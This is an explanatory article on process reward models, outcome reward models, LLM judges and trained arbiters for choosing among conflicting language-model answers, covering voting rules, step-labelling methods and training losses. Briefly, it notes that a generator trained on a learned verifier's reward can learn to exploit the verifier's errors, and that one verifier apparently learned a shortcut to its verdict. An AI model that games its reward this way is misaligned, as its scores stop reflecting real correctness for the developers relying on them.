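# Process reward models and small trained arbiters: choosing between conflicting answers from language models

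## What has to be decided when a model's answers conflict?

A large language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Developers train process reward models and small arbiters to help choose among these answers. A process reward model scores each step of an answer's reasoning, and a simple rule uses the scores to pick an answer. An arbiter reads several conflicting answers together and picks one. Both are used mainly in mathematics, programming and other work where an answer is either right or wrong but no one available knows which.

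The model that produces the answers is called the *generator*. Each answer, together with its reasoning, is a *candidate*. A *verifier* is anything that scores a candidate for correctness, whether a trained model or an ordinary program.

A language model's answers can conflict because its text is generated partly at random. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, and at higher values it draws unlikely tokens more often. A single different token early on can change the rest of the reasoning. *Funnel of Thoughts* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that every further token is another chance to diverge, so models that reason for thousands of tokens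 before answering give conflicting answers more often. Candidate answers can also come from several different models, in which case differences in training are another source of conflict.

### How much there is to gain

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single sample is correct. *Pass@N* is the chance that at least one of N samples is correct, which makes it the score of a perfect chooser. Researchers usually estimate it by drawing a larger pool of n candidates for a problem, counting the c correct ones, and working out how often a random handful of k would contain at least one of them:

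$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) defines the *generation-verification gap* as pass@N minus the accuracy of the selection method in use, averaged over problems. The gap measures how often the generator produced a correct answer but the selection method chose a wrong one.

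Park and colleagues drew 32 candidate answers per problem from each of six open reasoning models. On two years of the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, a single candidate was correct 60.7 per cent of the time on average (pass@1), and at least one of the 32 was correct on an average of 83.1 per cent of problems (pass@32). Choosing a correct candidate whenever there was one would therefore have added more than 22 points without changing the models. Taking the most common answer reached 75.0 per cent, about 8 points short of perfect selection. On two easier sets of problems, the gap was under 3 points.

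The gap between pass@N and accuracy after selection can be much wider. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a model on questions that require long web searches. Its pass@N rose from 9.3 per cent with one sample to 38.3 per cent with sixteen, but the best of three selection rules reached 24.6 per cent.

The term "generation-verification gap" has other meanings, which can mislead readers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the accuracy a model gains when a verifier's scores filter its outputs, so a large gap in that sense is desirable. For comparing ways of choosing between answers, it is more useful to treat the gap as a shortfall.

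### Three rules, three answers

Suppose a generator produces eight candidates for one problem, a verifier scores each between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is B.

| Final answer | Verifier scores | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| B (correct) | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A *majority vote* takes the final answer that most candidates give. It picks A. *Best-of-N* keeps the single candidate with the highest verifier score. It picks C. A *weighted vote* adds up the scores of all the candidates that share a final answer and takes the largest sum:

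$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} \text{score}(i)$$

Only this rule picks the correct answer, B. Three of the eight candidates are correct, so pass@1 on this problem is about 37.5 per cent. A random set of four candidates would contain no B 5 times in 70, so pass@4 is about 93 per cent.

The vote fails because it ignores what the candidates contain. Best-of-N fails because it relies on the single highest score, so one wrong candidate scored too high is enough to give the wrong answer. The weighted vote is right despite the verifier's mistake about C because three decent scores add up to more than one excellent one. But if the verifier had given each A candidate 0.5, the sum for A would have been 2.0 and the weighted vote would have been wrong too.

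To win a "majority" vote here, an answer needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half of all votes. A in the example has exactly half. The software that counts votes has to recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same answer, and it needs a rule for ties. *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which groups equivalent answers, ignores unreadable ones and breaks ties at random. Under that procedure, two readable votes are no better than one sample, because a disagreement between them is settled at random. Counting identical answers is of little use for computer programs or essays, where hardly any two candidates match.

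More samples do not rescue a vote that leans the wrong way. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a short proof. Let γ be the difference in probability between the model's most frequent answer and its runner-up, and let m be the number of different answers the model can give. A vote over K independent samples returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

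$$1 - (m-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

If the generator in the example really gave A half the time, B three-eighths and C one-eighth, γ would be 0.125, and a vote over 500 samples would return the wrong answer at least 95 per cent of the time. A correct answer can win without an outright majority. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) notes that the result also depends on how the wrong answers split. If the four A candidates had each given a different number, B would have won with three votes. Park and colleagues show a real case in which the vote failed, a competition problem where the most common answer among 32 candidates from a 7-billion-parameter model was 2 and the correct answer was 9.

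The example is arranged to favour the weighted vote, which does not always win in practice. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tested all three rules on groups of eight candidates from a small generator, Qwen3-1.7B, scored by a 72-billion-parameter reward model. On the 2025 AIME, the plain vote got 45.9 per cent, best-of-N 40.4 and the weighted vote 38.5. When they switched off the generator's extended reasoning, which cut its pass@1 from 35.7 to 10.0 per cent, the order reversed, with the plain vote at 15.4 per cent, best-of-N at 18.6 and the weighted vote at 18.8. Scores help when they carry information that the vote lacks, which even a large verifier may not provide.

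### What can do the choosing

| Chooser | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Checking program | A candidate, with tests or a formal statement to check it against | Pass or fail |
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | The question and one complete candidate | One score |
| Process reward model (PRM) | The question and one candidate, split into steps | A score for each step |
| LLM judge | Written instructions, the question, and one or more candidates | Text containing a grade or a preference |
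| Trained arbiter | The question and two or more conflicting candidates | The number of the chosen candidate, or a new answer |

A checking program is usually the best choice where one exists. Unit tests run code on inputs with known outputs, and proof checkers such as Lean confirm every step of a formal proof. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues let one model make 250 attempts at fixing each of a set of real software faults, and used the projects' own tests to find the attempts that worked. The share of faults solved rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. But a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and most mathematics is not written in Lean. Learned verifiers are meant for questions that have no checking program, which are the majority.

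An ORM and a PRM differ in where they place their scores. Given a question x and steps s₁ to s_T, an ORM returns one number for the whole. A PRM returns a number r_t after each step t, having read the question and everything up to that point. The survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, writes the usual form as

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})\big)$$

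where f is the trained model, θ stands for its adjustable weights, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A PRM can thus indicate where a solution goes wrong. To rank whole candidates it needs a further rule that boils its step scores down to one.

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. It needs no special training and can explain its verdict, but its grades tend to be coarse. In the set-up of Saad-Falcon and colleagues, judges return only 0 or 1, while reward models return any value between 0 and 1. If a judge approves five of eight candidates, its grades do not show which of the five is best.

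These categories overlap in practice. Some reward models write a critique before they give a score, and an LLM judge that compares conflicting answers and picks one performs the same task as an arbiter but hasn't been trained for it.

### Scoring or comparing, choosing or writing

Reward models normally score candidates one at a time, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of candidates. The system can use the scores to weight a vote, or decline to answer when they fall below a cut-off. However, scoring candidates separately doesn't involve comparing them. If two candidates diverge at the fourth line, a model that reads them side by side can focus on that line.

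Comparing candidates takes more organising. Finding the best of eight in pairs takes seven comparisons in a knockout tournament, or 28 if every candidate is compared with every other. An arbiter can instead take all eight in one prompt, if they all fit. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, discarded training prompts longer than 16,000 tokens. An earlier version of the method, *GenSelect* (2025), gave the selector summaries of the solutions because including the full reasoning had brought no significant benefit in early trials.

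An arbiter can also either select one of the candidate answers or write a new one. The selector that Toshniwal and colleagues trained returns the index of one candidate, so its accuracy can never exceed pass@N. AggLM, the arbiter from *The Majority is not always right*, writes a new solution. It is told that all, some or none of the candidates may be correct, and that it can fix mistakes and combine useful parts. In principle, this lets it answer correctly when every candidate is wrong, but it can also introduce errors into a correct solution.

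Toshniwal and colleagues prefer choosing an existing answer to writing a new one, partly because choosing is easier to train. Trainers can check every candidate once beforehand and then know the right reward for any selection, whereas each newly written answer needs its own check. Toshniwal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the supposedly new answers were often copies of one of the inputs. How much writing adds over choosing should therefore be measured case by case.

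### With or without the answer in view

In *reference-based* judging, the model sees a known correct answer or solution and mostly has to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing. In *reference-free* judging, it has to work out whether the candidate is right without a known answer or solution to consult. The same model can do both.

Benchmarks mostly use reference-based grading. For the LoHoSearch questions, Zhao and colleagues had two language models grade each response under two prompts and averaged the results, because a single combination of model and prompt could be too strict or too lenient. So even grading against an answer key is somewhat imprecise. A system that must choose between conflicting candidates in real use has no answer key, so a judge's accuracy at grading against references is poor evidence of how well it would choose without them.

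Developers train a verifier on questions with reference answers. They use the references to mark each candidate answer right or wrong, and the verifier learns to predict the mark from the question and the candidate alone.

### Teaching a model to choose

Using a model to choose between answers rests on the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) offers some support. Eight open models that were taught invented facts could confirm a fact before they could recall it. Small models do not benefit automatically, however. Song and colleagues (2024) found that, for the smallest models they tried, filtering answers to mathematics problems by the models' own scores brought no improvement under nearly every method of checking. Similarly, Toshniwal and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter model, when only prompted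 to select among eight candidates, scored 48.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME against 45.4 for a single sample, a difference well inside the noise. After training for the task, it reached 65.0.

There are two main ways to do the training. The usual one for a reward model is to fine-tune a language model, that is, to continue its training on examples of one particular job. A language model normally ends in a layer that produces a number for every token in its vocabulary. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, describe, developers generally replace that layer with a *scoring head*, a small layer that produces a single number r. They then show the model marked examples, with y = 1 for correct and y = 0 for wrong, and adjust its weights to reduce the loss

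$$-\big[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

In the eight-candidate example, the score of 0.8 for the wrong answer C gives a loss of 1.61, while a score of 0.7 for the correct answer B gives a loss of 0.36. Training therefore corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which suits models that answer in text. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, a reward function scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For AggLM, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A learned verifier can also supply the reward when training the generator itself, but the generator can then learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

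Trained verifiers of this kind go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). They wrote a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems, GSM8K, and fine-tuned a generator on it. They then drew 100 candidate solutions per training problem, marked each by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the marks. At test time the system drew 100 new candidates and returned the one the verifier scored highest. A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues noted a weakness in their labels, which is that some candidates reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and are still marked correct.

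Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) took up that weakness in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, the first full comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on answers. Both of their reward models made a prediction after every step, but they were trained on different labels. The ORM's label at each step recorded whether the candidate's final answer was right, while the PRM's recorded whether the steps so far were right. The answer key could supply the ORM's labels automatically, but Uesato and colleagues had to pay people to read the solutions for the PRM's.

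## Where do the labels for reasoning steps come from?

An answer key shows whether a final answer is right, but not whether each step leading to it is, so developers training a PRM have needed another source of step labels. They have paid people to write them, estimated them by repeated sampling, and taken them from stronger language models. More recently, they have found ways to train a PRM with few or no step labels.

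### People reading line by line

PRM800K is the best-known set of human step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built it. The set holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. A single version of GPT-4, fine-tuned to write one step per line, generated all the solutions.

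For PRM800K, annotators read each solution from the top and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check. A positive step also brings the solution closer to its end. Any other step is negative. Annotators could see the correct final answer, which sometimes cleared up their misunderstandings, but they had no worked solution, because it might have biased them towards one approach. In about 95 per cent of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. This shortened the work but left the dataset with almost no labels for steps after a mistake.

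Before the main phase, each annotator marked 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers at least 75 per cent of the time. The researchers mixed more test questions into the later work and removed annotators whose accuracy fell too far. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels but left roughly a quarter out of training, because they either belonged to these checks or came from tasks the annotator could not finish.

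The choice of solutions to label also mattered, because a PRM learns little from a solution with an obvious blunder. Lightman and colleagues therefore picked "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current PRM scored highly although their final answers were wrong. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of them. They did this for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. To estimate the benefit, they ran a smaller experiment in which their large PRM supplied the labels instead of annotators, and found this kind of selection about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random.

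The selection also skews the data towards wrong answers. Only 14.2 per cent of the solutions end in the correct answer, although 73.1 per cent of the steps are correct. PRM800K therefore contains few examples of a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, the case that answer-key labels get wrong. Even so, a PRM trained on it chose answers better than an ORM did in Lightman and colleagues' own comparison. The main objection to human labels is their price, which rises with the length and difficulty of the solutions.

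### Letting a model finish the solution

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotator with a *completer*, a language model that carries a partial solution through to a final answer. They defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the correct answer. To label step t, the completer writes N continuations from the end of that step, and a program compares their final answers with the answer key. Each continuation is a *rollout*. If k of the N rollouts are right, the two possible labels are

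$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k \ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0\end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}$$

If two of eight rollouts reach the correct answer, the step's hard label is 1 and its soft label is 0.25. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight rollouts per step. They chose hard labels, which let them train the PRM as an ordinary language model that predicts one of two special tokens. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without annotators.

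The method replaces paid human labeling with computation. A ten-step solution needs 80 rollouts, each of which may be as long as a full answer. If the 440,000 solutions averaged only five steps, they would have needed more than 17 million rollouts.

OmegaPRM, the method that Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) present in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, saves most of this work by using binary search to find only the first error. For a solution of eight steps with a wrong final answer, the completer starts from the end of step 4. If any rollout succeeds, the first error is assumed to come later, and the search moves to step 6. If a rollout succeeds there too, the search moves to step 7, and if every rollout from step 7 fails, step 7 is the first error. At eight rollouts per probe, these three probes take 24 rollouts, compared with 64 for labelling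 every step. OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree, so that later searches can start from them. However, a single misleading probe sends the search into the wrong half of the solution.

### What eight rollouts get wrong

Rollouts often give misleading results because their success depends on the completer as well as the step. Suppose a step is wrong, but the completer recovers from the error 10 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent, so the hard label is more likely than not to be "correct". If a step is right, but the problem is so hard that the completer solves it only 5 per cent of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent, and the hard label is then "incorrect".

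Neither more rollouts nor a stricter rule cures both errors:

| Rule for calling a step correct | Wrong step (10% recovery) labelled correct | Right step (5% success) labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 8 | 57% | 66% |
| At least 2 successes in 8 | 19% | 94% |
| At least 1 success in 32 | 97% | 19% |

Soft labels do not help here either. On average they give the wrong step 0.10 and the right step 0.05, so the wrong step ranks higher.

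Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, looked for these errors in ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 solutions on which people have marked the first wrong step. They ran eight rollouts per step with four different completers. Rollouts placed the first error too early mostly on problems that the completer seldom solved. A strong completer tended to place the error too late on problems that it usually solved, because it could recover from the mistake. A better completer therefore places the first error too early less often, but too late more often.

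### Labels from a stronger model

A large language model can also read a solution and point to its first wrong step, much as an annotator would. This takes one reading per solution instead of dozens of rollouts, but the model typically errs by overlooking mistakes. On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench, the general model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 90.9 per cent of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 36.6 per cent of the flawed ones. ProcessBench combines these two accuracies into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Averaged over four sets of problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had an F1 of 61.2, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9.

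Judges have improved since then. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured scores of 79.4 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and 79.3 for Claude-4.7-Opus. But a PRM trained on a judge's labels still learns to miss the errors the judge misses.

In January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team at Alibaba argued in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that rollout labels estimate whether a solution will succeed more than whether the current step is correct, and that PRMs trained on them accept flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer. They combined rollouts with a judge and kept a training example only when the two agreed.

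Agreement helps if both sources are usually right and make mistakes on different steps. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 70 per cent of one type of wrong step, and rollouts independently identify 80 per cent. When the two agree, they are right 90 per cent of the time. But for the step with 10 per cent recovery, eight rollouts are right only 43 per cent of the time. When the judge agrees with them, the shared label is right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the judge alone. The filter also requires running both the judge and the rollouts, and it discards disputed examples, which are likely to include many of the hard ones.

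### Cleaning up rollouts without a judge

Ding and colleagues tried to remove the noise using only the completer's own results. In their method, SCAN, a small model writes 64 or 128 solutions to each problem. The share that reaches the right answer is the model's *self-confidence* on that problem. If self-confidence is high, SCAN treats every step in the right-answer solutions as correct and runs rollouts only on the wrong-answer ones. It leaves out wrong-answer solutions to problems the model seldom solves, where rollouts most often mislabel correct steps as wrong.

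SCAN then softens the labels near the suspected error. Let c_t be the share of successful rollouts from step t. For the two steps before the first one with no successes, and for that step itself, the label is

$$\hat{y}_t = \min\!\left(\frac{c_t}{\text{self-confidence}},\, 1\right)$$

and earlier steps keep the hard label. Suppose the model solves a problem 80 per cent of the time, every rollout from step 7 fails, and two of eight from step 5 succeed. The hard label for step 5 would be 1. SCAN gives it 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31, because a model that normally solves the problem has suddenly begun to struggle. Dividing by self-confidence also makes labels from weak and strong completers more comparable.

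With a 1.5-billion-parameter model as both generator and completer, Ding and colleagues built 101,000 training examples in 174 GPU-hours. They put the inference cost at 6 per cent of that of plain rollout labelling. A larger version added examples from two other small models. They compared the resulting PRMs with others built on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math models:

| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 |
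|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 445,000 | 28.9 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 |
| SCAN, smaller set | 101,000 | 56.8 |
| SCAN, larger set | 197,000 | 59.1 |
| Rollouts filtered by a judge, Qwen team | 1,500,000 | 73.5 |

The training sets differ in size and in the problems they contain, so label quality can't explain the whole difference in scores. But PRMs trained on filtered labels did much better than those trained on human labels, and those trained on plain rollout labels came far behind, even though there were more rollout labels than human ones. The difference almost vanished when the same PRMs chose among eight candidates from a 7-billion-parameter generator, with the plain-rollout PRM averaging 68.3 per cent accuracy and the Qwen team's averaging 70.1.

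SCAN's average lead over human labels comes mainly from the easy GSM8K problems, where its larger version scored 80.9 against 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On OlympiadBench, the human-label PRM led by 50.7 to 45.9. The SCAN model found more of the errors there but accepted only 47.8 per cent of the correct solutions, against 87.3 per cent for the human-label PRM. This may be because SCAN trains mostly on problems that its small completers can easily solve.

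### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid labelling steps altogether. Their *implicit PRM* is an ORM written in an unusual form. Let π_ref be a frozen language model and π_θ a copy in training. The score of a whole solution y to a question x is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

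where β is a positive constant. One way to train it is with the usual ORM loss, so the answer key supplies every label.

The step rewards then follow from the rules of probability. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the successive parts. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so r(y) splits into one term per step:

$$r(y) = \sum_t r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})}$$

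If β is 1 and training has halved the probability of a step, the step's reward is log 0.5, or −0.69.

Any sum can be split into parts, so this alone does not show that the parts mean anything. The better argument concerns the running total up to step t:

$$\sum_{i \le t} r_i = \beta \log \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, s_{1:t})}\!\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The expectation is over every way the frozen model might finish the solution. Substituting the definition of r(y) confirms the identity. Each completion contributes π_θ(y)/π_ref(y), weighted by its probability under π_ref. The π_ref terms for the completion cancel, and the π_θ terms add up to 1 over all completions. This leaves the ratio for the steps already written, and β times its logarithm is the left-hand side.

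The running total is therefore a kind of average over all possible rollouts, computed without sampling any of them, and r_t is how much step t changes it. But the average is of the model's learned score, which may be wrong, rather than of actual success. The exponential also gives extra weight to the best completions, especially when β is small, so a flawed step can again look good if it is possible to recover from it.

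Fan and colleagues retrained the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found it weak at locating errors. Its ProcessBench F1 was 26.7 with 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions and 41.5 with 197,000. The same model trained on SCAN's step labels reached 61.7.

### No labels at all

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) also do without the answer key. They start from the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to a "+" or "−" written after each step. To test whether the first error is at step j, they put a "+" after every earlier step and a "−" after step j, then add up the log-probabilities of those marks.

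Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gives a plus probability of 0.9 for the first, 0.3 for the second and 0.6 for the third, each time assuming every earlier step is a plus. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.1. For step 2 it is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and for step 3 it is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.11. The probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.16, which leaves step 2 as the best guess.

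On its own, this is an LLM judge that reports probabilities instead of text. Gadetsky and colleagues improve on it by placing several marked solutions in one prompt, so the model judges each in light of the others. They then train a PRM by reinforcement learning to propose error positions that make the joint score high. The joint score can become misleadingly high when every solution has the same error position, so they had to add a correction. The finished PRM processes solutions one at a time, so the longer prompts are needed only during training. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same data.

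On all four parts of ProcessBench, the PRM had a higher F1 than the same 14-billion-parameter model used as a judge. The gain was 8.5 points on GSM8K and about 13 on the two hardest parts, where the PRM's scores were still modest, at 42.7 and 39.8. When choosing among eight candidates, it averaged 60.1 per cent, and an otherwise identical PRM trained with human labels averaged 60.0. Every PRM in that comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8, so the test could hardly distinguish good labels from poor ones.

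Humans also influenced the training data. Gadetsky and colleagues removed the labels from PRM800K but kept its solutions, most of which OpenAI had selected using an answer key and a PRM trained on annotators' labels. We don't yet know how well the method works on solutions that weren't selected this way.

### Rewarding only the final verdict

Fan and colleagues returned to outcome labels with a method called TIPS. Their verifier reads a candidate, reasons about it in writing, labels each step, and gives a verdict on the answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, whatever the step labels are. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to the same candidate and reinforces every token of those with above-average rewards, including the reasoning and the step labels. A response that catches the real error is more likely to end in the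 right verdict, so training should favour careful checking.

Fan and colleagues support this with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

Here Z is the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R what the model has worked out before it starts writing. The left side is the information the reasoning carries about the steps. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the reasoning is written, H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty corresponding to the verdict's error rate P_e, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. With 0.9 bits of initial uncertainty, a 5 per cent error rate and 0.1 bits of remaining uncertainty, the reasoning must carry at least 0.51 bits about the steps. The inequality does not guarantee that the step labels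 printed after the reasoning will reflect this information.

In mathematics, outcome labels were mostly enough to train a model to judge solutions. Training on 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2, compared with 78.3 for the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM and 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini used as a judge. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 63.8 to 77.7, but when Fan and colleagues had it output labels without reasoning first, the gain shrank from 13.9 points to 0.7. Training the same model to solve problems instead of judging solutions left its F1 at 62.8, so better mathematics alone doesn't explain the improvement.

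Two annotators also read the verifier's output for 60 solutions. It had correctly located the first error in 47, and its explanation was accurate in 38 of those.

The method's results depend on the model it starts from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept improving at the final verdict, but its step labels improved and then got worse, which suggests it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. The link between steps and outcome is also weaker outside mathematics. An agent that searches the web or uses software can fail because it left something out, without taking a plainly wrong step. On a benchmark of such tasks, TIPS raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy at finding the first error from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent.

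### Steps that a rule can check

Some tasks follow a fixed procedure, so a program can check the steps. FOVER, a system described by Zheng and colleagues, labels reasoning steps with formal tools such as the proof assistant Isabelle. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) applies the idea to medicine, where reviewers rate clinical trials for risk of bias. For one type of bias, reviewers following the guidelines check whether the trial reports randomisation, whether the method was truly random, whether anyone could have predicted the sequence, and whether the groups differed at the start. A decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

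Pronesti and colleagues call their set of checks a *verifiable process reward model* (VPRM), although it contains no trained scorer. They use it to train a generator. At each step, a program gives credit for asking the right question and for answering it correctly, and the generator gets a further reward if the final rating is right. Their main test uses F1 to measure how well the final ratings match the reviewers'. Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.6 without this training, 70.2 after training on the final rating alone, and 76.7 when the step checks were added. On two other test sets, the step checks added only 0.5 and 2.1 points.

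Replacing the rules with learned step scorers lowered F1 to 56.1 with a prompted language model and 53.4 with a PRM for medical reasoning. Both are well below the 70.2 from outcome rewards alone, although the paper's text describes the learned scorers as an improvement.

The exact checks rely on inexact labels. Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, wrote the answer treated as correct for each step after seeing the reviewers' true rating, so it could have chosen answers to fit that rating. Two master's students checked 20 of the records and found 96.7 per cent of the labels correct. The decision tree can test whether a rating follows from the model's own answers without using these labels. The trained model's ratings passed this test 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B.

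## How does a process reward model turn steps into a score?

The standard PRM is a language model with a small change at its output. Software first splits the candidate into steps. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, from the Qwen team, splits at blank lines. The PRM then reads the question and the candidate, and outputs a score at the last token of each step. One pass is enough because the model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the end of step 3 depends only on the question and the first three steps.

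There are two common ways to get a number out of that state. The Qwen team replaced the model's output layer with a scoring head. Lightman and colleagues kept the output layer and trained the model to predict a token standing for the step's label, so that the probability of the "positive" token serves as the score. Either way, training on hard labels reduces the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\big[\,y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\big]$$

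where r_t is the score after step t, y_t is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and T′ is the number of labelled steps. This is the ORM's loss applied at every step. Suppose a solution has two correct steps followed by a wrong one, and the PRM scores them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. The three terms are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20, so two-thirds of the correction comes from the wrong step that the PRM liked. For soft labels, the Qwen team used the squared difference between score and label instead.

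T′ is often smaller than the number of steps, because human labels usually stop at the first error and the Qwen team deleted any later steps from its rollout data. A PRM trained this way has not been trained to score the steps after an error.

### Three meanings of a step score

Two PRMs can share this design and still measure different things, depending on their labels. Suppose a generator has a 40 per cent chance of solving a problem, and consider four steps it might write next:

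| Next step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.40 | 0 |
| Finds a useful substitution | Yes | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| Makes a true statement that leads to a dead end | Yes | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Makes a slip that the generator often catches later | No | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Human labels mostly train a PRM to predict whether a step is correct (the second column). Soft rollout labels train it to predict the chance of reaching the right answer from that step (the third column). The Qwen team calls models that predict this chance *value models* and reserves "PRM" for models that judge correctness, though most researchers use "PRM" for both. The two kinds of model can rank steps in opposite orders. A value model would score the slip above the dead end, which is sensible when deciding which partial solution to continue, but not when checking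 whether a finished argument is sound.

The last column measures *progress*, or how much a step raised or lowered the chance of success. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rewarding Progress* that step scores should measure progress when they are used to guide a search or train a generator.

### Measuring progress with a second model

Their argument starts from *beam search*. The system keeps a few partial solutions, samples several next steps for each, and continues only with the highest-scoring results. If the score is the chance of success, a solution that began well can keep its place after a poor step. In one of Setlur and colleagues' examples, the search keeps a step that lowered its solution's chance by 0.05 and drops one that raised another solution's chance by 0.20. They therefore add progress to the score:

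$$Q_\pi(s_{1:t}) + \alpha\,\big[\,Q_\mu(s_{1:t}) - Q_\mu(s_{1:t-1})\,\big]$$

Here Q_π is the generator's chance of success from a given point, and α sets the weight of progress. The bracketed term is the change in the chance of success for a second model μ, called the *prover*. In reinforcement learning, this kind of difference is called an advantage, so Setlur and colleagues call a model trained to predict it a *process advantage verifier*, or PAV. They need the prover's rollouts only to make training data.

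Measuring the generator's progress with another model avoids two problems. A weak generator fails from almost any starting point, so its chance of success is near zero both before and after a step, and the difference is little help in judging the step. Training the generator on the scores creates the second problem. Standard reinforcement learning already compares each step with the average result from the same starting point, which is the generator's own progress. Adding that progress again makes the updates larger without changing their direction.

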